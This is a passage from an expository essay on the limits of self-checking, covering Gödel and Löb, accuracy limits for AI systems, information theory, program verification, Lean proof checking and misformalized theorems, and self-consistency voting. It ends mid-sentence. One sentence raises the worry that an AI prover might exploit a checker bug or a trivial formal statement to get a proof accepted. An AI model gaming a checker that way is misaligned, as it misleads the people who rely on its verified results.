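Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is about whether a theory can prove that it is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Let T be a theory whose axioms a program can list and which contains enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs. "T is consistent" can then be written as a sentence of arithmetic, roughly that no proof in T ends in 0 = 1. The theorem is that if T is consistent, T does not prove this sentence. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including this one, so a proof in T that T is consistent would show that T is inconsistent.

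Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. One might hope that T could at least endorse its own methods, by proving "If T proves S, then S" for any sentence S. Löb showed that T proves this only for sentences that it proves anyway. His argument uses a sentence C that is equivalent to "If T proves C, then S". Suppose T proves "If T proves S, then S". Then:

1. T can prove that if it proves C, it also proves "If T proves C, then S", because the two are equivalent.
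2. T can also prove that if it proves C, it proves that it proves C, because a program can check proofs.
3. Combining these, T proves that if it proves C, it proves S.
4. By the assumption, T therefore proves "If T proves C, then S", which is equivalent to C. So T proves C.
5. Since T proves C, it also proves that it does, and S follows.

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which S is 0 = 1. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to an AI system that reasons by formal proof and has to decide whether to build a successor that reasons in the same way. To approve the successor in general terms, the system would need the principle that whatever such proofs establish is true, which Löb ruled out.

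These theorems apply only to theories that are strong enough. Dan Willard has constructed weak theories that prove their own consistency but cannot prove that any two numbers have a product. A stronger theory can also prove a weaker one consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using a principle that goes beyond it, and standard set theory proves the same thing. Someone who doubted set theory would want its consistency proved in a still stronger theory, so at each stage the assurance comes from outside the theory.

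The theorems also don't cover claims about physical things such as bridges. Even a theory that proved its own consistency would not show that its other theorems were true. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot refute the statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", so adding that statement as an axiom produces a theory that is consistent but has a false axiom. The traffic system had a simpler problem. It lacked the information that a truck had hit the barrier, rather than a proof, and no additional axiom about proofs would have supplied that information.

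### Accurate, trusted and human-level

A language model is not a formal theory. It has no axioms, and it can contradict itself without thereby producing every sentence. But it is a program, and Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, adapted Gödel's method to programs that answer questions. They consider any AI system that takes an instance of a task and either solves it or abstains, for example by answering "don't know". Their result depends on three definitions:

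- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. Suppose that the task is to judge whether computer programs always come to a stop, and call the AI system A. Now consider a program G, which does the following:

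1. Run A on the question of whether G always stops.
2. If A answers yes, loop forever.
3. If A answers anything else, stop.

If A answered yes, G would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never answers yes, so G always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can conclude that G stops, but A cannot output that conclusion. This version assumes that A always finishes and gives the same answer each time. The full proof removes both assumptions by having the program examine a supposed record of A's computation instead of running A.

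More time or better training does not remove the limitation, because an improved A could solve G but not another program built around the improved system. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version for finite problems. For any time limit, there is a program that people can show with a short proof will not stop within the limit, but an accurate A must abstain on it unless it computes for nearly as long as the limit. Another version replaces accuracy with calibration, which means that a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Even if its probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.25, a calibrated system that always finishes must abstain on some program that provably stops at least 99% of the time.

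A fails on G because G does the opposite of what A predicts. Someone could write a program that does the same to a person's prediction, so this doesn't show that people have an insight that machines lack. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop, loops forever if she says yes, and stops otherwise. Bob, who trusts Alice never to say anything false, can work out that the program will stop, but Alice can't truthfully say so. In the same way, a second AI system that assumed A was accurate could solve G. C. H. Whiteley made a similar argument in 1962 in reply to the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had argued from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines. Whiteley's example was a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert it, though everyone else can. Panigrahy and Sharan do not defend Lucas's conclusion, and they mention the objection that humans cannot be certain their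 own reasoning is sound.

The theorem is compatible with knowing that a system is accurate. A program that answers "don't know" to every question is plainly accurate, but it is useless. The limitation that the theorem places on every accurate and trusted system is much smaller than that. A system lacks human-level reasoning, as Panigrahy and Sharan define it, if it leaves even a single instance unsolved, and they grant that it could still solve a vast number of interesting ones.

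Trust in this sense is an assumption, which may rest on a proof, on testing or on a mistake. If A is inaccurate, it may answer yes, and G will then loop forever even though the people who trusted A have "proved" that G stops. Their confidence in G is only as good as their evidence about A, and the theorem does not specify where that evidence comes from.

### Proofs that grounding must come from outside

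Zhangchi Liu (2025) applies these methods more ambitiously. *An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem* offers what he calls a definitive proof, in several stages, that a symbol system could never connect its symbols to the world by itself.

The argument relies on Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string of 0s and 1s, written K(*g*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because there is no shorter way to specify them than to list them. Liu represents a world as a string *g* and holds that a system S grounds that world if S can compress *g*. This means that K(*g* | S), the length of the shortest program that produces *g* with the help of S, is much less than the length of *g*.

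The opening theorem is that a purely symbolic system, which Liu defines as one whose code has no specific information about any particular world, can ground almost no worlds. The proof is a counting argument. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but far fewer short programs, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can be compressed by more than *c* bits. For *c* = 20, that is less than one in a million.

The counting argument is correct, but it applies to every system. Neither a robot with cameras nor a person can compress a typical random string. The theorem is also about nearly all possible strings, whereas descriptions of the world are easy to compress because the world has seasons, timetables and other regularities. Compression is also a poor substitute for reference. A file-compression program can compress the traffic system's log without any connection to the bridge, and a person can refer to last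 week's lottery numbers even though nothing compresses them.

The weak points of this argument are easier to see when it is put in terms of logic. If a purely symbolic system is defined as one whose symbols have no connection to anything outside it, then it follows from the definition that its symbols are ungrounded. This leaves open whether a language model is such a system. People who think that a model's words inherit their reference from human writers, or that training gives its internal states functions that concern the world, will deny that it is.

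The logical version next gives the system a fixed set of meanings and equates being groundable with being derivable inside the system. Gödel's method then supplies a sentence D that is equivalent to "D is not groundable". If D is not groundable, it is a truth that the system cannot ground. If D is groundable, it is false, which is a contradiction only if false sentences cannot be groundable. Something close to this assumption holds for derivability in a consistent theory, because a theory that derived D would prove both that D is derivable and that it is not. Grounding is different because the words of the false stock record were grounded too, so D might simply be grounded and false. The argument works for derivability, which Gödel had already dealt with, but extends to grounding only if one accepts that the two are the same.

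A later stage of Liu's proof uses a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. For any consistent formal system, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L. Liu concludes that a fixed learning algorithm cannot ground worlds that are too complex. But by his own definition, grounding a world means finding a short description of it, which shows that its complexity is low. Chaitin's theorem limits proofs that complexity is high, so it does not prevent a system from finding a short program, running it and checking that it produces the string.

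The argument's most useful claim is that a system cannot deduce how to ground a new world from its existing code. Liu reasons that computation cannot create information, so the system needs input from outside, "for instance through observation or learning". A program could list every possible map of a city, but it would need information from the city to pick out the right one. Training data are such input, so the claim does not rule out that a language model is grounded. It does suggest a limit on what a model can establish by further computation once it has its data.

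### What processing cannot add

Information theory has an exact statement of that limit. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose that X is a fact, Y is the data about it, and Z is whatever a system computes from the data. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the data processing inequality. Nothing done to the data can make the result more informative about the fact than the data were.

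Suppose the bridge is open on half of all mornings, and the traffic system's only information is a single record, "open" or "closed", which is wrong 10% of the time at random. The record supplies about 0.53 of the one bit of information needed to determine whether the bridge is open. The system has only four fixed ways of turning the record into an answer, however elaborate its computation.

| Way of answering | Share of answers that are right |
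|---|---|
| Repeat the record | 90% |
| Reverse the record | 10% |
| Always answer "open" | 50% |
| Always answer "closed" | 50% |

The system could also choose among these at random, but its score would be a weighted average of the four, so no amount of processing can raise it above 90%. Rereading the record does not help, because on mornings when the record is wrong, every reading gives the same wrong answer.

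The system could not even discover the figure of 90% from its records. If each morning is independent of the others, the log will look the same whether the records are wrong 10%, 40% or 90% of the time, with about half of the entries "open". Roxanne faced the same problem. Someone would have to visit the bridge on a sample of mornings to find the error rate.

The limit depends on the conditions of the example. If the bridge were open on 95% of mornings, a system that knew this could ignore the record, always answer "open" and be right 95% of the time. But that figure is also information about the world, which the system must have got from somewhere. New data can also raise the limit. With three independent records, each wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be right on 97.2% of mornings.

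For a language model with no tools, the chain runs from the fact to what people wrote, to the model's weights, and then to its answer. The inequality does not imply that such a model is unreliable. Thousands of people have independently recorded which city is Australia's capital, so the data may leave almost no doubt. If only one careless source recorded a fact, the limit may be low. If a model can search for fresh reports or receive images from a camera, the limit also depends on those data.

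### What computation can add

The data processing inequality seems to rule out kinds of learning that do happen. Mathematicians learn new things by reasoning from axioms they already have. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength without studying human games. It used only the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which take little space to describe, so by the usual measures it would have gained hardly any information.

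Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard measures of information mislead because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, the rules of chess contain everything there is to know about chess. Similarly, the number 8,051 determines its two prime factors, so in the standard sense anyone who has the number has all the information about them, though most people would still have to work to find 83 and 97.

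The researchers propose epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, as a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. They look for the model that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed computing budget. Epiplexity is the amount of information in that model. Whatever the limited observer can't predict counts as randomness, even if an observer with more computing power could predict it. For a neural network, a rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between its training loss curve and its final loss, because a network with a lot of structure to learn usually keeps improving for a long time.

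One of their illustrations is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power would calculate every step, but a limited observer does better by learning that certain patterns move across the grid like objects, and how they behave when they meet. These objects aren't written into the rules. In this sense a model can learn more than was contained in the process that generated its data, and it can improve by training on data that other programs produced.

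This limits the information argument and narrows Liu's claim that a system's own computation cannot supply what it needs. A system may infer much less than its data allow, and more computation can correct this. Suppose the traffic system has a list of ships due that morning, their heights, a tide table and the clearance under the bridge. It may have no record that the bridge will lift at ten, but it could work this out. The data processing inequality still sets the limit, and computation determines how close the system comes to it. In the single-record example, there was nothing to work out, so extra computation did not help.

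Epiplexity also measures structure without regard to truth. Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not show whether what a model has learned is relevant to a particular task. A model could learn a lot of structure from a description of an imaginary city without getting any better at predicting when a real bridge will close.

AlphaZero was in a better position because the rules of chess determine who has won. It could play against itself and calculate from the result that a strategy had failed. The traffic system has no rules from which to calculate whether a truck hit the barrier at 8:50.

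## Proofs that a program or theorem meets its specification

When programmers and mathematicians can state exactly what would count as success, they are in a position like AlphaZero's, because a computer can then check a formal proof. The computer can check each step without any information about what the symbols stand for, so proof checking is an internal check. It is much stricter than rereading an answer, because the checker rejects the whole proof if a single step is invalid.

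### Factoring 14

A specification states what a program must achieve, and the program sets out how to achieve it. In Smith's example, the specification for a milk round is to make one delivery at each store by the shortest total route, and the program is a list of turns and stops.

Smith's main example is a program that factors numbers. Its specification is to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program outputs 1 and 14, and it outputs 1 and C for every other number C too. The proof contains no mistake, because 1 × C = C. The programmer wanted factors other than 1 and C but forgot to include that requirement in the specification.

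Smith adds the condition that neither number is 1, and then notices that −1 and −14 still qualify. Excluding negative numbers leads to another problem.

| Specification | An answer for 14 that satisfies it | What the programmer overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| A × B = C | 1 and 14 | 1 is a factor of everything |
| A × B = C, and neither A nor B is 1 | −1 and −14 | Factors can be negative |
| A × B = C, and both A and B are greater than 1 | 2 and 7 | A prime such as 13 has no such factors |

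In every row, the proof compares one formal description with another. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call this correctness, and proposed the name "relative consistency". When a program and its specification disagree, the specification is no more likely to be right than the program, and in practice programmers adjust both until they match. He still thought the work useful, because it forces people to spell out their assumptions, and they often notice mistakes while constructing the proof. But the programmer found the factoring error by running the program on 14 and comparing the answer with what they wanted.

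Specifications for physical things are harder to complete. Smith imagined ordering a refrigerator under a contract that requires a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a volume of half a cubic meter and a limit on power. The contract omits any requirement that the refrigerator be quieter than a jet or not fling objects across the room when someone opens the door. The contract is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will violate the temperature requirement if the customer puts a running toaster inside.

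### Fetzer and his critics

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected that almost nobody would read a long, dull proof about a program, whereas mathematicians read one another's proofs and reject many of them. The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in 1988, in "Program Verification: The Very Idea". He argued that people can prove things conclusively about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a running program is part of a physical machine. People can learn how a machine behaves only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that trying to guarantee a program's performance was fruitless and could do harm.

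The article provoked furious letters. In one of the calmer replies, Bevier and two colleagues argued that a physical AND gate behaves so much like the logical operation "and" that the difference hardly matters. They added that physics would be impossible if no mathematical description could apply to a physical device. They also gave up the claim to certainty and described program verification as a science that makes highly accurate predictions.

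In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise argued that much of the dispute came from what he called the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. A proof of program correctness is about a model of the computer. As with any applied mathematics, how well it applies to a physical computer depends on how well the model fits. Astronomers cannot prove where a satellite will be next week, but orbital mechanics is still useful. Barwise thought that models of computers were better than most, because people design computers and understand how they work.

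Barwise illustrated the position Fetzer was attacking with a well-known remark by the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. A reader, Richard Dudley, wrote that Hoare's sentence had included the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" was ambiguous, since it could mean the room the computer stands in or a mathematical description of that room.

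Barwise agreed with Fetzer that no proof guarantees what a machine will do, but rejected his inference that proofs are of little use. He was more worried that the algorithm might be wrong for the task, which would make it pointless to prove that the program carries it out. To prove that a whole computer system does its job, someone would also have to model its surroundings and its users, including what the users believe and whether they can handle a mouse, which he thought was much harder than modeling the solar system.

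### Bugs in verified systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues published a study of where verified software goes wrong. They examined three distributed systems (software running on several computers that cooperate over a network) that had been proved correct by their developers. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

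Eleven of the bugs were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the operating system, the disk or the network. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that checked the proofs. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although such bugs are common in distributed systems without proofs. These results fit Barwise's view better than Fetzer's. The proofs seem to have eliminated the errors they covered, and most of the remaining errors were at the boundary, where the model made false assumptions about the operating system or the network.

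### Why mathematics is a special case

A theorem about prime numbers, unlike a running program, does not depend on an operating system. Smith made an exception for mathematics because the world it models consists of abstract structures, so the relation between model and world is "relatively unproblematic".

If the axioms are true, a valid proof that there are infinitely many primes guarantees that there are. The traffic system's log gave no such guarantee about the accident at the bridge, because it would have been the same with or without the accident. An internal check of a proof can therefore establish that a mathematical output is correct, given the axioms. Gödel's second theorem explains why assurance about the axioms has to come from elsewhere.

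However, the checker establishes only the theorem as written in a formal language. Mathematicians mostly write in a human language with some symbols, and a translation can go wrong in the same way as the specification for factoring. The result is a misformalization, a formal statement that differs from the claim its author meant to express, and a valid proof of it proves a different theorem.

### How Lean checks a proof

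Most of the recent cases involve Lean, a programming language and proof assistant created by Leonardo de Moura. A person or an AI system writes a statement and then a proof. Lean translates both into a more basic language and passes them to its kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects the proof.

In that basic language, a statement is a type, which specifies what would count as a proof of it, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even" is a function that takes a proof that some number is divisible by 4 and returns a proof that the number is even. Given a proof that 12 is divisible by 4, it returns a proof that 12 is even. If the user instead supplies a proof that 12 is divisible by 3, the types do not match and the kernel rejects the step. The kernel checks every Lean proof, however long, by making many such comparisons.

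In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) summarize the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel rejects a proof that contains a mistake, whether a mathematician, a search program or an unreliable language model wrote it, and nobody has to understand how the author found the proof.

Formal proofs can be much longer than ordinary ones because they cannot simply cite a result that is missing from the library. An OpenAI model's solution to one problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the research organization Epoch AI notes that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines derive a deep result that the paper could simply cite.

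The kernel checks a proof relative to axioms, of which Lean has three standard ones. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third allows objects related in a specified way to count as equal. A user can add further axioms, including false ones, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. According to Lean's reference manual, the marks that normally appear beside a proved theorem also appear when the theorem depends on an earlier result that contains a "sorry". A separate command reveals the omission by listing every axiom the theorem relies on.

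### Ways a certificate can mislead

The mathematician Terence Tao has written that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence in a result, but that one produced by AI without an expert's supervision may be unsatisfactory or even worthless. He lists these dangers:

- The proof may add axioms beyond the standard three.
- It may rely on malicious metaprogramming, code that interferes with how Lean processes other code.
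- The formal statement may contain a subtle error that allows a proof on a technicality. Tao considers this a particular risk if AI also wrote the statement.

The command that lists axioms deals with the first danger. The last is harder to detect, as an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about AI-generated proofs, makes clear. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a short Lean version:

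for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed, but nobody will be able to prove it.

A theorem's statement can look right even when a definition it relies on is wrong. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, redefined the plus sign for whole numbers as multiplication, in a single line, and then proved "1 + 0 = 0". The proof passed the standard checks of the time, and the kernel made no error, since 1 × 0 is 0. Kripke's sceptic suggested that "plus" might secretly stand for another function, as the plus sign did here. In Lean, unlike in Kripke's example, anyone can look up the definition, but this helps only if someone does.

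*Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who think they have proved something, warns against confusing stating a theorem with proving it. In Lean, a user can define the statement that 2 + 2 = 5 and name it without proving it. It is also easy to write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", whether or not it expresses that hypothesis correctly. The checklist recommends using the statements in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where maintainers have checked the translations of several famous theorems and conjectures. For anything else, an expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

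### Errors in the checker

The kernel is itself a program, and a bug in it could let through a proof of a false statement. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a related fault in Lean, which can evaluate expressions faster by running compiled code. The ordinary method proved that a particular piece of text was empty, and the faster method proved that it was not. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the security firm could then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the fault about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

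Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that bugs of this sort were rare until AI models became good at finding them. People also began to worry that an AI system might exploit a bug when it could not find a proof. Breitner had not seen one do so unless asked. The standard precaution is to export the proof and run it through several independently written checkers, in the hope that they do not share a bug.

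Breitner also supervised Anthropic's Claude models in writing a checker, con-leche, together with a proof that it is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that this means everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory in which it is true. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the set theory is consistent. The official kernel would probably have rejected a faulty proof, so although this check may look epistemically circular, it differs from Roxanne's method, which could never have counted against her fuel gauge. A proof about con-leche's code does not cover the compiler that turns the code into a running program. To guard against compiler errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, with a proof that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

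These measures don't answer Fetzer's point, because all the checkers run on physical machines. But a false theorem would be accepted only if several programs written in different languages failed in ways that let the same proof pass. That is much less likely than a mistake in the statement, which none of the checkers would detect.

### Two problems of Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems, which Thomas Bloom began collecting on a website in 2023 (Quanta Magazine, 2026). They became a popular test for AI. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) started a forum discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, by asking whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert, replied that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right before anyone got excited.

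Bloom explained that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three coauthors. Aristotle proved the easier one, which left out a hypothesis and appeared in two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. The proof was short, and Bloom judged its difficulty to be at the level of a mathematics competition. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder problem and miswritten it.

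Aristotle's proof is correct, and Erdős did publish the problem it solves. If Bloom's guess is right, the mismatch between what Erdős wrote and what he meant existed for 28 years before Lean was involved. In problem 480, by contrast, the error was in the formalization, and an AI system found a trivial proof that depended on it. In both cases the kernel correctly accepted the proof, but someone who knew the mathematics had to judge the proof's significance.

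### Ten results, then 722 manuscripts

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science by an internal version of its Astra model. Each result came with a manuscript, an explanation of the reasoning and a Lean proof, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*. The Lean files declared only the three standard axioms and left no proofs out. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* adds that a person still has to read each formal statement to check that it is the conjecture named in the title, because an error there would produce "a theorem that is true and off target" without any warning.

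Two days after the release, a mathematical note identified a reversed condition in one of the printed proofs. This is the opposite of a misformalization. If the formal statement is right, a slip in the manuscript does not affect the theorem, because Lean's kernel checks only the formal proof. But someone who reads the printed proof to understand why the theorem is true will be misled, and Lean's acceptance of the formal proof does not help them.

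In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and it withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel catches this sort of mistake because the faulty step would not follow from the one before it.

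About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the code did not always cover the main result. The Xena post counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that in around 38 cases, or one in eight, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code in these cases stated the main theorem, but a reader could easily assume that a paper with Lean code has had its theorem checked by Lean.

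### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct after answering four questions.

| Question | How the community answered it |
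|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

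In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms. Programs did nearly all of this work, apart from the first row. The people who vetted the statement had very little to read compared with the length of the proof.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes complex inputs. In Mathlib's version, the hypothesis is that every s with ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes each condition to examine what it contributes. The statement is false if it doesn't exclude negative even numbers, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½.

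The exclusion of 1 was added later. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to make ζ(1) about −0.977. When David Loeffler announced an early version of the formal statement, it did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Because the value is not 0, Lean can prove that the two versions are equivalent, but the specialists who wrote the first version were right partly by luck.

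Few statements are this compact. The Xena post describes a formalization of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, whose statement rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formalizing mathematics on a large scale but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library would be an example, since every later theorem that used it would not mean what its author intended.

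### Finding a wrong statement

In 2025, Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh reported discrepancies between the formal and informal statements of more than half the problems in miniF2F, a set of 488 problems that researchers use to test AI provers. The problems were short and had been in use for years. However, some discrepancies are harmless, and a benchmark of competition problems may be less carefully written than Mathlib, so this is not an estimate for research mathematics.

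Even a low rate of error in formal statements can matter, because the statements a system proves are not a random sample of those it attempts. Suppose researchers formalize 1,000 open problems, and 50 of the formal statements contain a mistake that makes them trivial. An AI system proves all 50 of these and 2% of the other 950, which is 19. Of its 69 checked proofs, 72% prove the wrong theorem. If a stronger system proves half of the other 950, the share falls to about 10%. An easy success should therefore look more suspicious when the real problems are harder for the system.

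Mistakes that make a statement false are less dangerous, since they prevent a proof. For this reason, the Xena post treats Axiom's proof as by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is right. If the definitions had left out one of the groups on the list, the theorem would have been false and the proof would have failed. A mistake that made the list too broad would not have stopped the proof. For example, if the definitions had accidentally allowed every finite simple group onto the list, the theorem would have been true but trivial.

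AI provers can also help find misformalizations, as one did with problem 480. In the discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers suggested running AI systems on a whole collection of formal conjectures and reporting their successes, their failures, and the cases in which they exposed a wrong statement. A proof that is much too short, or a quick counterexample, gives people a reason to reread the statement. This check can miss a mistake that makes a hard problem only slightly easier, and someone still has to decide whether the error is in the original problem or its formalization.

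Another approach is to prove small facts about a definition and compare them with what mathematicians already know, as *The Twenty Lines* does with ζ(−2). The programmer who tried 14 did the same. Each test compares the specification with a case that people understand independently, so it can expose an error that a proof about the program would not reveal.

Developers could also have two AI systems translate the same theorem separately, then use Lean to try to prove the translations equivalent. If the proof fails, at least one translation may be wrong, but even if it succeeds, both may contain the same mistake. For example, if both systems overlooked that Lean's natural numbers include 0, they would produce matching but incorrect versions of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof of equivalence would still be valid.

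## Agreement among a system's own answers

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes someone who is unsure whether he remembers a train's departure time correctly and checks by recalling how the timetable page looked. Unless something can test that second memory, Wittgenstein writes, it is as if the person bought several copies of the same morning paper "to assure himself that what it said was true".

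Extra copies of a newspaper can expose some mistakes. If a smudge in one copy makes a bridge's closing time look like 16:00 instead of 10:00, other copies would reveal the error, because smudges differ from copy to copy. But if the reporter wrote down the wrong time, every copy will repeat it. A second newspaper would be a real check if it sent its own reporter to the bridge, but not if it reprinted the same story.

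Anyone can easily get a language model to answer the same question many times. The answers can differ because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. Developers use agreement among these answers to choose one and to estimate how much to trust it.

### Voting over sampled answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the best-known method. Until then, researchers had usually taken a single answer, which the model produced by choosing the most probable token at every step. Wang and colleagues replaced this with three steps:

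1. Give the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before its answer.
2. Sample many solutions to the new problem, 40 in the main experiments.
3. Ignore the reasoning and take the most common final answer.

In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. The model's single answer was 40, because it subtracted 20 from 60 but not the last 15 miles. In one sampled solution, it subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. In another, it calculated that the second stop was at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25. Wang and colleagues reasoned that different correct solutions must reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers.

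On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It raised a much weaker model's accuracy only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The team also found that an answer was more likely to be right when more of the samples agreed on it, and suggested using low agreement as a warning that an answer may be wrong.

The right answer can win without a majority. If 16 of the 40 samples are right and the other 24 are split evenly among six wrong answers, the right answer wins by 16 votes to 4. It does need a majority if the wrong samples all give the same answer, as they must when the question has only two possible answers.

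### Semantic entropy

Votes are harder to count when the answers are sentences instead of numbers, because two sentences can give the same answer in different words. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They designed it to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of the protein and sometimes another.

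The method also has three steps. The researchers first sample ten answers to a question. A language model then sorts them into clusters, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital. Finally, the researchers calculate the entropy of the clusters:

SE = −Σ P(*c*) ln P(*c*)

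P(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster *c*. In the simplest version of the method, it is the share of sampled answers in that cluster.

| How the ten answers are divided | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten mean the same | 0 |
| Seven, two and one | 0.80 |
| All ten mean different things | 2.30 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer looks more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording.

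The sorting can go wrong. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method put them in different clusters and treated the model as uncertain. The researchers acknowledge a more basic limitation, that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training text repeated a common misconception. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia might name Sydney ten times out of ten, and its semantic entropy would then be 0, the same as for a model that always named Canberra.

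### When a majority is evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose five voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake makes no other voter's mistake more likely. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

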